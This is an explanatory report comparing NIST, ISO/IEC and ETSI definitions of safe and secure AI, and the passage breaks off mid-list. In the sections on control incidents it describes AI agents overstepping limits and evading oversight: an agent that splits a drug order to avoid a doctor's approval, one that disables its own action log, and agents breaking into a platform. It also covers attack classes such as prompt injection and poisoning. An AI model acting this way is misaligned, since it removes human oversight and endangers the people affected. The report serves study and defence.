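# How NIST and other standards bodies define safe and secure AI

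## What "safe" and "secure" mean in the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

In technical standards for artificial intelligence (AI), "safe" and "secure" describe different properties, and a system can have one without the other. Broadly, a safe system does not endanger people, property or the environment, and a secure one prevents unauthorized access to the system and its data.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) contains the best-known American definitions of "safe" and "secure" AI. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is an agency of the US Department of Commerce that publishes measurement methods and technical guidance but does not regulate AI companies. ISO (the International Organization for Standardization), IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) and ETSI (the European Telecommunications Standards Institute)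 also publish relevant standards. ISO and IEC work through national member bodies and issue joint documents under the label ISO/IEC. ETSI writes standards for telecommunications and information technology, some of which support European Union law.

In a 2020 law, Congress directed NIST to write the framework, but nobody has to follow it, and NIST does not certify those who do. A certifiable standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI systems, is also voluntary, but it consists of requirements, so an outside auditor can check whether an organisation meets them and certify it. Laws are binding on everyone they cover, and some refer to the NIST framework.

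### The older meanings of the two words

Engineers have long defined safety in terms of risk. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51, is guidance for people who draft standards concerning the safety of people, property or the environment. It defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", as quoted in *Risk and Safety*, a training page from the sensor maker Keyence. The definition in the first edition was "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". Both definitions allow some risk, which is why a chainsaw can count as safe, but someone has to decide how much is tolerable. The IEC uses the 2014 wording in its vocabulary for electrical energy storage and notes only that intolerable risk "should be defined case by case".

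The 2018 edition of ISO/IEC 27000, the overview document for a large family of security standards, defined information security as preserving the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, which means keeping data private, correct and accessible. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a short vocabulary also known as TS 5723, repeats that definition and notes that other properties, such as authenticity and reliability, can also be included. A new edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), replaced the 2018 text in July 2026. The certification company DQS reports that the new edition has broadened the definition beyond the three properties, though ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, still describes information security management as centred on them.

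### Seven characteristics

NIST took up both traditions and put them in a longer list. In the framework's third chapter, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a trustworthy AI system has seven characteristics:

- valid and reliable (it meets the requirements of its intended use, and goes on doing so)
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent (people can get information about it, and somebody answers for it)
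- explainable and interpretable (people can learn how it reached an output and what the output means)
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

NIST treats "valid and reliable" as the basis for the other characteristics, and relates "accountable and transparent" to all of them. The characteristics can conflict, and NIST warns that trustworthiness "is only as strong as its weakest characteristics". Because the list is long, "safe" has a narrower meaning here than "AI safety" has in ordinary talk. For example, a lending model that rejects applicants because of their ethnicity has a fairness problem under this framework, but perhaps not a safety problem.

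### "Safe": an outcome under defined conditions

NIST took its definition of "safe" from ISO/IEC TS 5723. A safe system does not, "under defined conditions", lead to "a state in which human life ...". ISO/IEC had adapted this definition from a 2017 standard on the software life cycle, which described safety as an "expectation" about a system, and changed that word to "property". This small change is useful because a tester can check whether a system has a property, but not whether it has someone's expectation.

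Under this definition, a system can be unsafe before anyone gets hurt. A robot arm that sweeps through an occupied walkway has endangered people even if it misses them all. Because the definition concerns the outcome and doesn't specify a cause, a dangerous state counts as a safety failure whether it results from a faulty sensor, a gap in the training data, a careless operator or a hacker. "Safe" therefore covers part of what most people would call security.

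The definition of "safe" covers only life, health, property and the environment. It leaves out livelihood, civil rights and privacy, though NIST addresses the last two under other characteristics of trustworthy AI.

The loosest part of the definition is "under defined conditions", because NIST does not say who defines them. In practice, the organisation that builds or deploys the system does. *AI RMF Core* (2023), NIST's chapter on what organisations should do, asks them to document the system's intended purposes and the settings in which they will use it (MAP 1.1). Narrow conditions make safety easier to claim. For example, a manufacturer that defines the conditions as dry roads in daylight can call a car safe even if its sensors do not work at night. Still, some such limit seems unavoidable, because no machine is safe under all conditions. NIST partly addresses this problem by also asking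 organisations to anticipate risks from uses beyond the intended one.

NIST's definition of "safe" omits Guide 51's idea of tolerable risk, so, read strictly, it is more demanding than Guide 51's. Elsewhere, NIST defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk in order to achieve its objectives, and states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". Where no law or sector guideline sets the level, organisations should set a reasonable one themselves. A company can therefore define both the conditions under which its product must be safe and how much risk it will accept. NIST does set one limit. Where severe harms are already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage the risk.

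### "Secure and resilient": protected properties and unexpected events

NIST describes a secure system as one that maintains confidentiality, integrity and availability through "protection mechanisms that prevent unauthorized access and use". ISO/IEC 27000 uses the same three properties. NIST cites no source for this description, which is a little odd because TS 5723, the vocabulary from which it took its definition of "safe", also defines security. TS 5723 defines it as "resistance to intentional, unauthorized act(s)" meant to harm or damage a system.

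The two definitions differ in ordinary cases. If a nurse opens the wrong patient's file by mistake and the software allows it, the event falls outside the ISO/IEC definition because it was unintentional. NIST's definition covers it because the access was unauthorised and breached confidentiality. If a thief copies a company's model and leaves the original running perfectly, NIST's definition covers the theft as a loss of confidentiality, but it is debatable whether the thief has harmed or damaged "a system", as the ISO/IEC definition requires.

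NIST defines a secure AI system as one that maintains confidentiality, integrity and availability through mechanisms that prevent unauthorised access and use. A system can lose one of these properties without any unauthorised access, as when a power cut takes it offline and makes it unavailable. Integrity is harder to interpret, because ISO/IEC defines it as the absence of unauthorised alteration for data but as "accuracy and completeness" for systems. Under the second meaning, any model that gives wrong answers lacks integrity, and nearly every malfunction would count as a security breach if NIST's definition did not also refer to unauthorised access and use.

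The definition also depends heavily on the word "use." NIST's list of common security concerns includes data poisoning (planting corrupt examples in the training data), the extraction of models or training data through the interface that customers use, and adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model produce errors). A customer with a valid login can submit an adversarial example. If that is a security failure, then "unauthorized use" must include forbidden actions by authorized users, and the framework does not define which actions are forbidden. NIST discusses this further in a separate taxonomy of attacks on AI.

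NIST puts resilience under the same heading as security, but resilience has a wider scope. A resilient system can withstand unexpected adverse events, or unexpected changes in its environment or use, and can "degrade safely and gracefully" when necessary. NIST added "safely" to the TS 5723 wording, "degrade gracefully", which links resilience to the framework's "safe" characteristic.

The relationship between security and resilience is less clear than their shared heading suggests. NIST writes that security "includes resilience" and adds measures to avoid, protect against, respond to or recover from attacks. But NIST's definition of resilience also covers floods, broken sensors and changes in the kind of people who use a product. Taken literally, this would make all of these security matters, which the definition of "secure" does not support. NIST probably means that a secure system needs,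 among other things, resilience against attacks.

NIST places robustness under "valid and reliable", separately from resilience. A robust system keeps "its level of performance under a variety of circumstances", including uses that its makers did not anticipate, and NIST adds that it should minimise potential harm to people in an unexpected setting. ISO/IEC had softened this definition too. An earlier standard required a system to keep its performance under "any" circumstances, which no system could do. Unlike robustness, resilience also covers how a system fails or recovers when it cannot go on as before.

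NIST therefore places the ability to shut down a system, modify it or have a human intervene when it strays from its intended function under "safe", as a practical approach to safety, and places adversarial use, abuse and misuse under resilience. Readers tend to expect the reverse. A chatbot that explains to a poisoner how to go undetected thus falls under security and resilience, although the danger is to human life and the definition of "safe" would also cover it. TS 5723 treats the power to intervene as a separate characteristic, "controllability". The framework does not. NIST recommends an off switch as a means to safety, but a system without one could still meet the definition of "safe" if it endangered nobody.

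### A hospital system that recommends drug doses

A hypothetical AI system reads a patient's record and recommends a dose, which a doctor usually approves. In one version, the doses are right, but an outsider can extract other patients' records through the query interface. In the other, nobody breaks in and no records leak, but the system recommends too much for small children and patients with kidney failure because its developers trained it mostly on adults with healthy kidneys.

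The leaking version is insecure by NIST's definition because unauthorised access has breached confidentiality, and it also does badly on "privacy-enhanced". It is probably safe, since no patient gets a harmful dose and the definition of "safe" does not list privacy among the things it protects. However, a leaked record can endanger someone, for instance by revealing a patient's new address to a violent former partner. The phrase "lead to a state" sets no limit on how many steps may lie between the system and the danger, so an evaluator has to decide how indirect a danger to count.

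In the misdosing version, the system is secure. It maintains confidentiality, integrity and availability in their usual sense, nobody has gained unauthorized access, and an ordinary security audit would find nothing wrong. It is not robust, because its performance drops when the patients change. It is also not resilient if that change was unexpected and the system keeps recommending doses without warning anyone.

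Whether the system is unsafe depends on the defined conditions. If the hospital defined them as all patients on its wards, the system fails because it endangers health under those conditions. If the developer's documents restrict it to adults with normal kidney function, the system technically meets the definition even when a child receives an overdose, and the fault lies with whoever used it on the child. That may be the right way to assign blame, but it is a poor way to find out whether the ward is safe, so a hospital buying such a system should check the defined conditions before relying on the safety claim.

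### What NIST asks evaluators to show

The framework turns its characteristics into activities under four headings: GOVERN, MAP, MEASURE and MANAGE. Under MEASURE, item 2.6 covers safety and item 2.7 covers security and resilience, and NIST words the two items very differently.

MEASURE 2.6 calls for regular evaluation of safety risks. The system must also be "demonstrated to be safe", its remaining risk must not exceed the risk tolerance, and it must be able to fail safely, "particularly if made to operate beyond its knowledge limits". Safety metrics should reflect reliability and robustness, real-time monitoring, and response times when the system fails. MEASURE 2.7 calls only for security and resilience to be "evaluated and documented". It sets no threshold, names no metrics, and does not require a demonstration that the system is secure.

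For the misdosing version, the clause on knowledge limits covers a case that the definition of "safe" could not. Even if the developer has excluded children from the defined conditions, an evaluator working from 2.6 should enter a child's record and check the result. The system fails safely if it declines to recommend a dose or alerts the doctor, but not if it confidently prints an overdose. For the leaking version, a hospital meets the literal requirements of 2.7 if it tests the system, finds that strangers can read patient files and writes this down. It would still have to deal with the finding under MANAGE, and NIST refers readers to its older cybersecurity frameworks for the detail, which may be why it wrote so little here. Still, someone who works through the MEASURE list alone will require the system to pass on safety, but on security will require only that the findings be written down.

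Both items cover only risks "as identified in the map function", so a danger that nobody thought of at the mapping stage goes untested. In the dosing case, the risk to children would be tested only if someone had already noticed that the ward treats them. The word "demonstrated" also sets a standard that current methods cannot always meet. NIST comes close to conceding this when it notes a lack of consensus on robust and verifiable ways to measure risk and trustworthiness, and warns that laboratory results may differ from those in real use.

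In July 2024, NIST extended the framework to generative AI, which produces text and images, with a companion document, the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1). The profile is organized by risk and covers twelve of them. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research institutions, lists the risks under their draft names, including "confabulation" (false statements that a model presents as fact), dangerous or violent recommendations, and information security. None is called safety. NIST notes which of the seven characteristics each risk relates to and attaches its suggested actions to the framework's existing items. The profile leaves both definitions unchanged, along with the text of the safety item, which *MEASURE 2.6*, a myctrl.tools reference page for compliance staff, reproduces word for word.

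### The revision

NIST is revising the framework, according to a notice above the online edition and another that was on NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page in June 2026. Neither notice gives a date or any draft text. NIST had always planned a formal review by 2028, but the White House prompted the current revision. According to a note now at the top of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 tasked NIST with removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

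The definitions of "safe" and "secure" don't mention any of those three subjects. The closest is the word "environment" in the list of what a safe system must not endanger, but that word covers harms such as chemical spills, regardless of anyone's views on climate change. Other passages seem more likely to be affected, such as the items on the environmental impact of training models and on diverse teams.

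The vocabulary around these definitions has changed faster than the definitions themselves. President Trump announced at the United Nations on 22 September 2026 that US documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or "SI", and he signed an executive order to that effect a week later (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*). By 30 September NIST had retitled its AI topic page *Super intelligence* (NIST, 2017), but the page still listed the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its old name.

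Drafts of neighbouring documents also keep the two definitions unchanged. NIST (2026) released a new version of its attack taxonomy on 9 November, in the new "SI" terms, with comments open until 18 December. In April, *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) proposed a companion profile for operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids. The profile would use the trustworthiness characteristics "as defined in the NIST AI RMF". Sheh and Stanley also plan to harmonise and bridge definitions of key terms between AI and infrastructure engineering, which could eventually affect how operators interpret "safe". A change could also come from the source document, TS 5723, which ISO/IEC was reviewing in July 2026.

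## How NIST separates attacks on AI from failures without an attacker

The framework's definition of "secure" doesn't specify which uses of an AI system are unauthorised. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to specifying them. The report, published by NIST in March 2025 as NIST AI 100-2, catalogues attacks on AI systems and defences against them. Like the framework, it is voluntary guidance. It is partly meant to give machine-learning researchers and cybersecurity staff a shared vocabulary.

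Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit "the statistical, data-based nature" of machine learning, and of defences against them. Guessing an administrator's password and deleting a model is also an attack on an AI system, but the same method would work on a payroll database. NIST leaves such attacks to older cybersecurity catalogues.

### How the catalogue sorts an attack

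Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by five properties:

- the type of system: predictive AI, which classifies things or forecasts values, or generative AI, which produces text, images and other content
- the stage of the life cycle at which the attack takes place, mainly training or deployment
- the attacker's goal, meaning the property of the system that the attacker wants to violate
- the attacker's capabilities, such as control over part of the training data, or merely the ability to send queries
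- the attacker's knowledge, from full knowledge of the model ("white-box") to almost none ("black-box")

Around 2016, for example, attackers tried to corrupt the learning of Gmail's spam filter, a predictive system, so that it would misjudge their malicious emails and let them through. The attack took place at the training stage, because the filter kept learning from new mail. The attackers controlled some of the training data and, as outsiders, probably knew little about the model.

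For a defender, the attacker's capabilities are probably the most useful of the five. With generative systems they include "resource control", the power to alter outside material that the model reads while it works, such as web pages or documents. A hospital that lets no outsider touch its training data may still run a model that reads referral letters from strangers, which exposes it to attacks that need only resource control. As for the attacker's knowledge, NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interface that ordinary users have. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to learn how a system would fare against the strongest possible attacker.

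### The numbered index

At the front of the catalogue is an index that gives each class of violation a number.

| Number | Class | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| NISTAML.01 | Availability violations | Disrupts other users' timely and reliable access to the system |
| NISTAML.02 | Integrity violations | Forces the system to perform badly in a way that serves the attacker |
| NISTAML.03 | Privacy compromises | Obtains restricted or proprietary information |
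| NISTAML.04 | Misuse violations (generative AI only) | Gets round technical restrictions that the owner has placed on the system's use |
| NISTAML.05 | Supply-chain attacks | Tampers with models or components that come from a supplier |

Availability, integrity and privacy are close to the classic aims of information security, except that "privacy" replaces "confidentiality". Vassilev and colleagues explain that researchers in this field use "privacy" for both personal data and secrets about the model. Stealing a copy of a company's model is therefore a privacy compromise, even if the model contains no personal data.

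NIST's catalogue defines integrity more narrowly than ISO/IEC, which defines it as "accuracy and completeness". For NIST, an integrity violation is a "deliberate interference" that makes the system's output serve the attacker's objective, so a model getting a sum wrong on its own doesn't count.

NIST lists supply-chain attacks beside the other classes, although the term describes where an attack enters and the other terms describe what the attacker wants. Someone who supplies a tampered model might want to steal data or make the model give wrong answers. The index has only one entry for these attacks, "model poisoning", which means tampering with the model itself. Such tampering can survive later safety training, and a buyer may not be able to inspect a model's weights (its learned numerical values) as programmers inspect source code. NIST calls designing models that withstand such tampering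 "a critical open problem".

Within a class, a third digit identifies the attack. Data poisoning, for instance, is NISTAML.013, which puts it under availability. The numbers also link the index to the passages on each attack. However, some attacks keep the same number in more than one class. Data poisoning is still .013 when NIST lists it under integrity. Prompt injection, in which untrusted input overrides the instructions of a more trusted party such as the application's designer, is NISTAML.018 under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse. An organisation that logs attacks by number should therefore log the class as well. Model poisoning has a different number for each of its three places in the index (.011, .026 and .051). According to a June 2025 notice on the web page for Vassilev and colleagues' report, the first page of the index also contains an error.

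### Where the catalogue stops

NIST takes the concepts of security, resilience and robustness in this catalogue from the risk framework, but not the concept of safety, which has no entry in the glossary. Vassilev and colleagues also use "robust" more narrowly, mostly for the ability to withstand attacks, so a model that is robust in their sense could still give children the wrong dose.

AI systems can also fail without an attacker, for example when a design mistake makes them inaccurate. NIST leaves out such flaws because the literature on adversarial machine learning does not cover them. This omission is a division of labour and does not imply that the flaws do less harm.

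The previous edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024) excluded "unintentional factors" from its scope, including biased data and algorithms, even where an adversary might exploit them. The 2025 edition drops both the mention of bias and the remark about exploitation. That seems an improvement, since many attacks exploit unintended flaws and would be hard to describe without discussing those flaws.

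The two kinds of failure are also connected in theory. Vassilev and colleagues cite a finding that if a model has any probability of showing an undesired behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it. Suppose a dosing model recommends a lethal dose in one ordinary case out of a million. This is inaccuracy, which the catalogue does not cover. But the finding implies that an attacker could in principle make the model recommend a lethal dose on demand, and the catalogue would cover that attack. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without removing it would still leave the model open to such a prompt. An attacker may never find the prompt, though, and NIST still sees value in testing models against attacks before release, because testing can make a successful attack harder.

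### Misuse violations and "misaligned outputs"

Some attacks in the catalogue are clearly dangerous to people. Vassilev and colleagues mention altered images that made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes. Such attacks are security problems with safety consequences. With generative AI, though, concerns about harm also affect how NIST defines the attacks.

A misuse violation occurs when an attacker deliberately gets round technical restrictions that the owner has placed on a generative system, such as those meant to prevent output that could harm others. NIST uses "technical restrictions" to mean defences applied to the system, such as training on human feedback or a developer's standing instructions to the model. At least for generative AI, then, a use is unauthorised if the owner has built in a restriction against it, but apparently not if only the terms of service forbid it.

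The definition depends on whether a user gets round a restriction, not on harm. If a poisoner tricks a chatbot into explaining how to go undetected after it has refused, that is a misuse violation. If the chatbot has no such restriction and simply answers, there is no violation, although the victim is in the same danger. It is arguably also a misuse violation when a customer gets a shoe shop's chatbot to write a poem, if the shop has restricted it to shoes. NIST leaves the kinds of misuse open on purpose, since the techniques for getting round restrictions are often similar whatever the restrictions are for. This is sensible in a catalogue of techniques, but it makes a count of misuse violations a poor measure of how dangerous a model is.

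The 2024 edition used the term "abuse violations" instead of "misuse". Vassilev and colleagues applied it to attackers who repurpose a system for fraud, malware or manipulation. This included outsiders who use a chatbot against its own user, for instance by making it give false summaries of documents, though the edition also listed false summaries under integrity. The 2025 edition classes such attacks on users as integrity violations and reserves "misuse" for getting around the owner's restrictions.

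The label "misaligned outputs" (NISTAML.027) is more confusing. In AI safety research, a misaligned model is usually one whose own goals or behaviour diverge from what its developers intended, with no attacker involved. NIST lists misaligned outputs under integrity violations and uses the number for attacks in which a third party plants instructions in material that the model reads, so that the outputs follow the attacker's wishes instead of the user's. A model that deceives its operator in pursuit of its own goals would not qualify, so a reader who searches the index for misalignment in the usual sense will find these attacks instead.

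According to NIST, how its catalogue of attacks relates to AI safety and security still needs to be worked out. Vassilev and colleagues write that adversarial machine learning is "neither a complete solution to, nor a subset of" any single characteristic of trustworthy AI. Resistance to attacks may also matter for AI safety, which they place beyond "the remit of security". Security requires ordinary secure software as well as defences against these attacks, and may require measures that belong to neither field.

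### When better security makes a system less accurate

Defences can also reduce safety. A system optimised to withstand attacks may be less accurate and less fair, while one optimised for accuracy alone tends to be less fair and less resistant to attacks. Vassilev and colleagues also report trade-offs between explainability and resistance to attack, and between privacy and fairness.

They suggest comparing systems by "Pareto optimality". A system is Pareto inefficient if some available alternative is better in one respect and no worse in the others. Imagine three versions of a dosing model:

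| Version | Correct doses in ordinary use | Attacks withstood |
|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 40% |
| B | 95% | 80% |
| C | 94% | 70% |

The hospital can reject C, because B is better on both counts. Compared with A, B withstands twice as large a share of attacks but gives a wrong dose to three more patients in every hundred. If attacks are rare, B could well hurt more people than A, even though it is more secure. NIST leaves the choice between A and B to the organisation, which should consider how likely attacks are and how bad each kind of error would be.

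The same problem affects testing. Vassilev and colleagues recommend measuring the properties together for any new defence, since separate tests can hide that a defence improves one property but worsens another. They acknowledge that this makes evaluation more expensive. It also may not show which of two defences is better overall.

### Agents, with and without an attacker

An agent is a program that takes actions on its own to reach a goal someone else has set, often with tools such as a web browser. The 2025 edition has only a short section on agents, in which Vassilev and colleagues describe security research on them as "still in its early stages". They warn that an attacker who hijacks an agent can make it take actions such as running code or sending out data, as well as produce text.

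The draft successor, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (SP 2400-102; Hamin et al., 2026), still sorts attacks by life-cycle stage and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, but gives agents much more prominence. NIST describes it as focused on attacks on agentic systems and defences against them, and has added a separate index of these attacks alongside the general one. NIST is taking comments until 18 December 2026, so the text may change.

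An AI agent can also do damage when nobody has attacked it. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which NIST issued in October 2026 with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, defines some of these cases as "control incidents". In a control incident, one or more AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise limits set by the operator. These limits may be explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures, and their purpose must be "to define the intended task scope or to ensure human oversight".

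"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take the action. A footnote adds that actions count as instructed if they result from an adversary's prompt injection or from a backdoor that someone intentionally put in the model. The agencies therefore do not treat these actions as the primary cause of a control incident, even though they may do as much damage as uninstructed ones.

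The definition does not require harm to anyone. If an agent disables the log of its own actions to finish a job faster, that could be a control incident even if the job goes perfectly. A control incident could also happen during development or testing. A "control near-miss" is an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The loosest terms in the definition of a control incident are "significant", which the agencies do not define, and "implicit". Operators rarely write down everything they take for granted, so two people may disagree afterwards about whether an implicit limit existed.

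NIST, NSA and CISA contrast control incidents with cybersecurity incidents, which NIST already defines using a federal statute. That definition covers an event that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system "without lawful authority". It also covers actual or threatened violations of law, security policies or acceptable use policies. In a cybersecurity incident, a system or information is the target, whereas in a control incident an AI system is the source. One event can be both, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. But a control incident need not involve computer security, and the agencies' examples include an agent that moves physical machinery or makes payments without authorisation.

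### One overdose, four possible causes

A hypothetical hospital uses an AI agent that reads patients' files and orders drugs. The agent may order doses up to a fixed limit but needs a doctor's approval for anything higher. A patient receives an overdose. The hospital had approved the system for patients of this kind, so the overdose happened under the defined conditions, and the system was unsafe by the framework's definition whatever the cause. Whether the system met the other definitions depends on what caused the overdose.

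| Cause | Safety failure | Attack under NIST AI 100-2 | Control incident | Cybersecurity incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hidden instruction in a file | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Plain inaccuracy | Yes | No | No | No |
| Uninstructed step past the operator's limits | Yes | No | Yes | Probably |

**Poisoned training data.** Someone planted false records so that the model would learn to order too much of a drug while staying under the limit. This is an integrity violation at the training stage. The footnote on control incidents mentions backdoors, not poisoned data in general, but an attacker who has taught a model to overdose patients has more or less directed it to do so. In any case, the agent stayed within its operator's limits. If a clerk had entered the same records by mistake, there would be no attack, and the overdose would count as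 inaccuracy. Staff on the ward might see no difference, so investigators would have to find out where the records came from.

An outsider hid an instruction in a referral letter telling the agent to raise the dose. This is an integrity violation at the deployment stage, and NIST would label the resulting order a misaligned output. Even if the instruction made the agent skip the doctor's approval, it would not be a control incident, because an adversary directed the action.

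In the case of plain inaccuracy, the agent misjudged how well the patient's kidneys worked and ordered a dose that was below the limit but still too high for the patient. No attacker was involved, and the agent broke no rule. Of the four definitions, only the safety definition covers this case, which may well be the most common in practice.

The agent needed approval for a large dose, but no doctor was answering. To finish its task, it split the dose into two orders, each small enough to go through without approval. Nobody told it to do this, and it bypassed a control meant to ensure human oversight. If the ordering software had rejected the second order, the event might have been a near-miss. The event is probably also a cybersecurity incident, because the agent broke the hospital's rules for using the ordering system and the statutory definition does not require an attacker.

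Real cases may be harder to classify. Suppose the hidden instruction asked only for a higher dose, and the agent decided on its own to split the order to evade the doctor. The adversary would have directed the overdose but not the evasion. The footnote refers to the "primary cause" of an incident, which suggests that investigators should weigh the adversary's instruction against the agent's own decision, but the agencies do not explain how.

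Plain inaccuracy still counts as an incident in a broader sense. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report, IR 8621, on a May meeting of more than 400 participants. The incidents it examines include attacks on AI systems and harms from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions", which would cover all four overdoses. NIST's next steps include updating SP 800-61, its guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents. Those guidelines contain the definition of a cybersecurity incident that the three agencies quote, but NIST cannot change the statute on which the definition is based.

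## How ISO/IEC and ETSI divide safety from security

NIST defines "safe" and "secure" in one framework. ISO/IEC defines both words in its vocabulary TS 5723, but its working documents on AI mostly deal with one or the other, and committees with different backgrounds write them. ETSI's main AI standard covers only security, though one of its definitions mentions safety.

### Managing AI under ISO/IEC 42001

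ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), known as ISO/IEC 42001, is a management-system standard. It sets requirements for how an organisation runs a process, not for how a product must perform. Any organisation that provides or uses AI can apply it. In outline, the organisation has to:

1. decide which of its activities the management system covers
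2. adopt an AI policy and set AI objectives that fit it
3. assess its AI risks and, separately, the impact of its AI systems on individuals, groups and societies
4. choose controls (measures that maintain or change a risk) and justify the choice in a "statement of applicability"
5. monitor the results, run internal audits and correct what went wrong

Annex A lists reference controls, but an organisation can leave some out or add its own. Its statement of applicability must still include every risk it has identified and the controls that address each one.

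The organisation decides most of what would matter to a patient. A note in the standard says that AI objectives "are set by the organization". Annex C suggests some, but it is "informative", meaning that it offers guidance and imposes no requirements. Its contents include accountability, AI expertise and data quality, according to ISMS.online, a compliance company. Safety and security have separate entries, so a hospital could in principle adopt a security objective for its dosing system and no safety objective. The impact assessment should prevent this, because a wrong dose plainly affects an individual.

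Under ISO/IEC 42001, the organisation also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, much as it does under the NIST framework. The standard sets no limit on the number of wrong doses. It defines 26 terms, including information security (in the older wording of ISO/IEC 27000), but it doesn't define safety.

### What a certificate shows

A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 shows that an outside auditor found that the organisation's process met the requirements, but not that any particular AI system is safe or secure.

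Suppose two hospitals use the same dosing model. One accepts one serious overdose per 10,000 orders, and the other accepts only one per million. Both can be certified if they assess and document the risk, choose controls and keep to their own limits. The standard doesn't set a stricter limit, though a law may.

The certificate may not cover the system in question. If a hospital limits its management system to the radiology department, the word "organization" in the standard refers only to that department, so the certificate does not cover the dosing model on the children's ward.

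There is still a case for checking the process, because a test result applies to the version tested, and hospitals update their software. ISO/IEC points out that systems that keep learning change their behaviour during use, so an organisation needs a way to notice this after the test. An auditor can also catch a hospital that ignores its own limits. A buyer would learn more from the scope, the statement of applicability and the risk criteria than from the certificate, and should ask for all three.

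The 2023 text is the first edition. European standards bodies have since adopted it, and the Slovenian version is SIST's *Information technology* (2026).

### Separate committees for safety and security

ISO and IEC have a joint committee for information technology, JTC 1. Within it, subcommittee SC 42 handles AI and wrote ISO/IEC 42001, and subcommittee SC 27 handles information security. Functional safety, an older engineering field, belongs to an IEC subcommittee, SC 65A.

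SC 42's documents share a vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, which covers AI concepts, the stages of a system's life cycle and the roles of the people involved. It is a reference for other documents and sets no direct requirements for a hospital. ETSI still cited the 2022 edition in December 2025. ISO/IEC 42001 takes its AI terms from ISO/IEC 22989 and adds a definition of information security. The committee's report on functional safety takes the same terms and adds definitions of safety and harm from IEC 61508, the main functional safety standard. The two documents therefore use the same definition of an AI model but start from different ideas of what needs protecting.

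**Functional safety** is the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly, such as a sensor that stops a press when a hand comes too close. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), applies the idea to AI. Like Guide 51, it defines safety in terms of tolerable risk. Risk combines the probability and severity of harm, which means physical injury or damage to health, property or the environment. In ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, risk is the "effect of uncertainty", which may be good or bad, so it could include a missed sales target.

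TR 5469 covers AI inside a safety function, non-AI safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI tools for designing safety functions. For example, if an AI system sets the rate of an infusion pump, an engineer could add a simple non-AI limiter that stops the pump above a fixed rate. The limiter works whether the excessive rate comes from a poisoned model or an unintentional error, but it would not protect a small child from a rate that is harmless for adults.

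Putting AI inside the limiter is harder to justify. Engineers normally check safety software against a specification, but a machine-learning model learns its behaviour from data, so there may be no full specification to check it against. If the model keeps learning, its behaviour drifts away from what the engineers tested. TR 5469 notes that some functional safety standards forbid AI outright.

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes methods and sets no requirements. BSI, the British standards body, still lists it as current in its catalogue. SC 42 and SC 65A are writing a follow-up series, TS 22440. Part 1 will contain requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project notice. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, consists of examples and, according to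 BSI, also covers how security threats can affect safety. It was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

**Threats to AI systems.** SC 27's document, ISO/IEC 27090 (*Cybersecurity — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems*), is newer, published on 14 October 2026. It gives guidance to organisations that develop or use AI. According to ISO27001security's commentary page, *ISO/IEC 27090*, the document covers at least a dozen kinds of attack, including data poisoning, model theft and prompt injection. It has about a page on each, describing the attack, its possible consequences, and how to detect and mitigate it.

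The same commentary criticises the document for largely disregarding design flaws, bugs and insiders, and concentrating on threats to the system's owner. A spammer who uses a chatbot to learn new spamming techniques mostly falls outside the focus of ISO/IEC 27090, because the spam mainly harms other people. NIST's catalogue would count the case as a misuse violation if the spammer got round a restriction.

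For the infusion pump, someone following TR 5469 would ask what happens when the rate is wrong and whether the limiter can be trusted to act. Someone following ISO/IEC 27090 would find out who could tamper with the training data or the inputs, and how the hospital would notice. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the hospital to decide who is responsible for both sets of questions and to keep records of the answers.

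The overlap seems to be mostly on the safety side. TR 5469, the functional safety report, has a section on malicious inputs, but ISO/IEC 27090, the security guidance, apparently has little on accidents. A hospital using only the security guidance could easily miss a model that gives children the wrong doses without any attack. If it used only the functional safety report, it would have some warning about attacks but no particular reason to worry about leaked patient records.

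### ETSI's baseline for AI security

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) is much more specific than ISO/IEC 42001 about what an organisation must do. ETSI's technical committee on Securing Artificial Intelligence wrote it, and ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting standards.

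The standard applies to AI models and systems, including generative AI, but is not designed for academics whose systems will never leave the laboratory. It has 13 principles in five phases:

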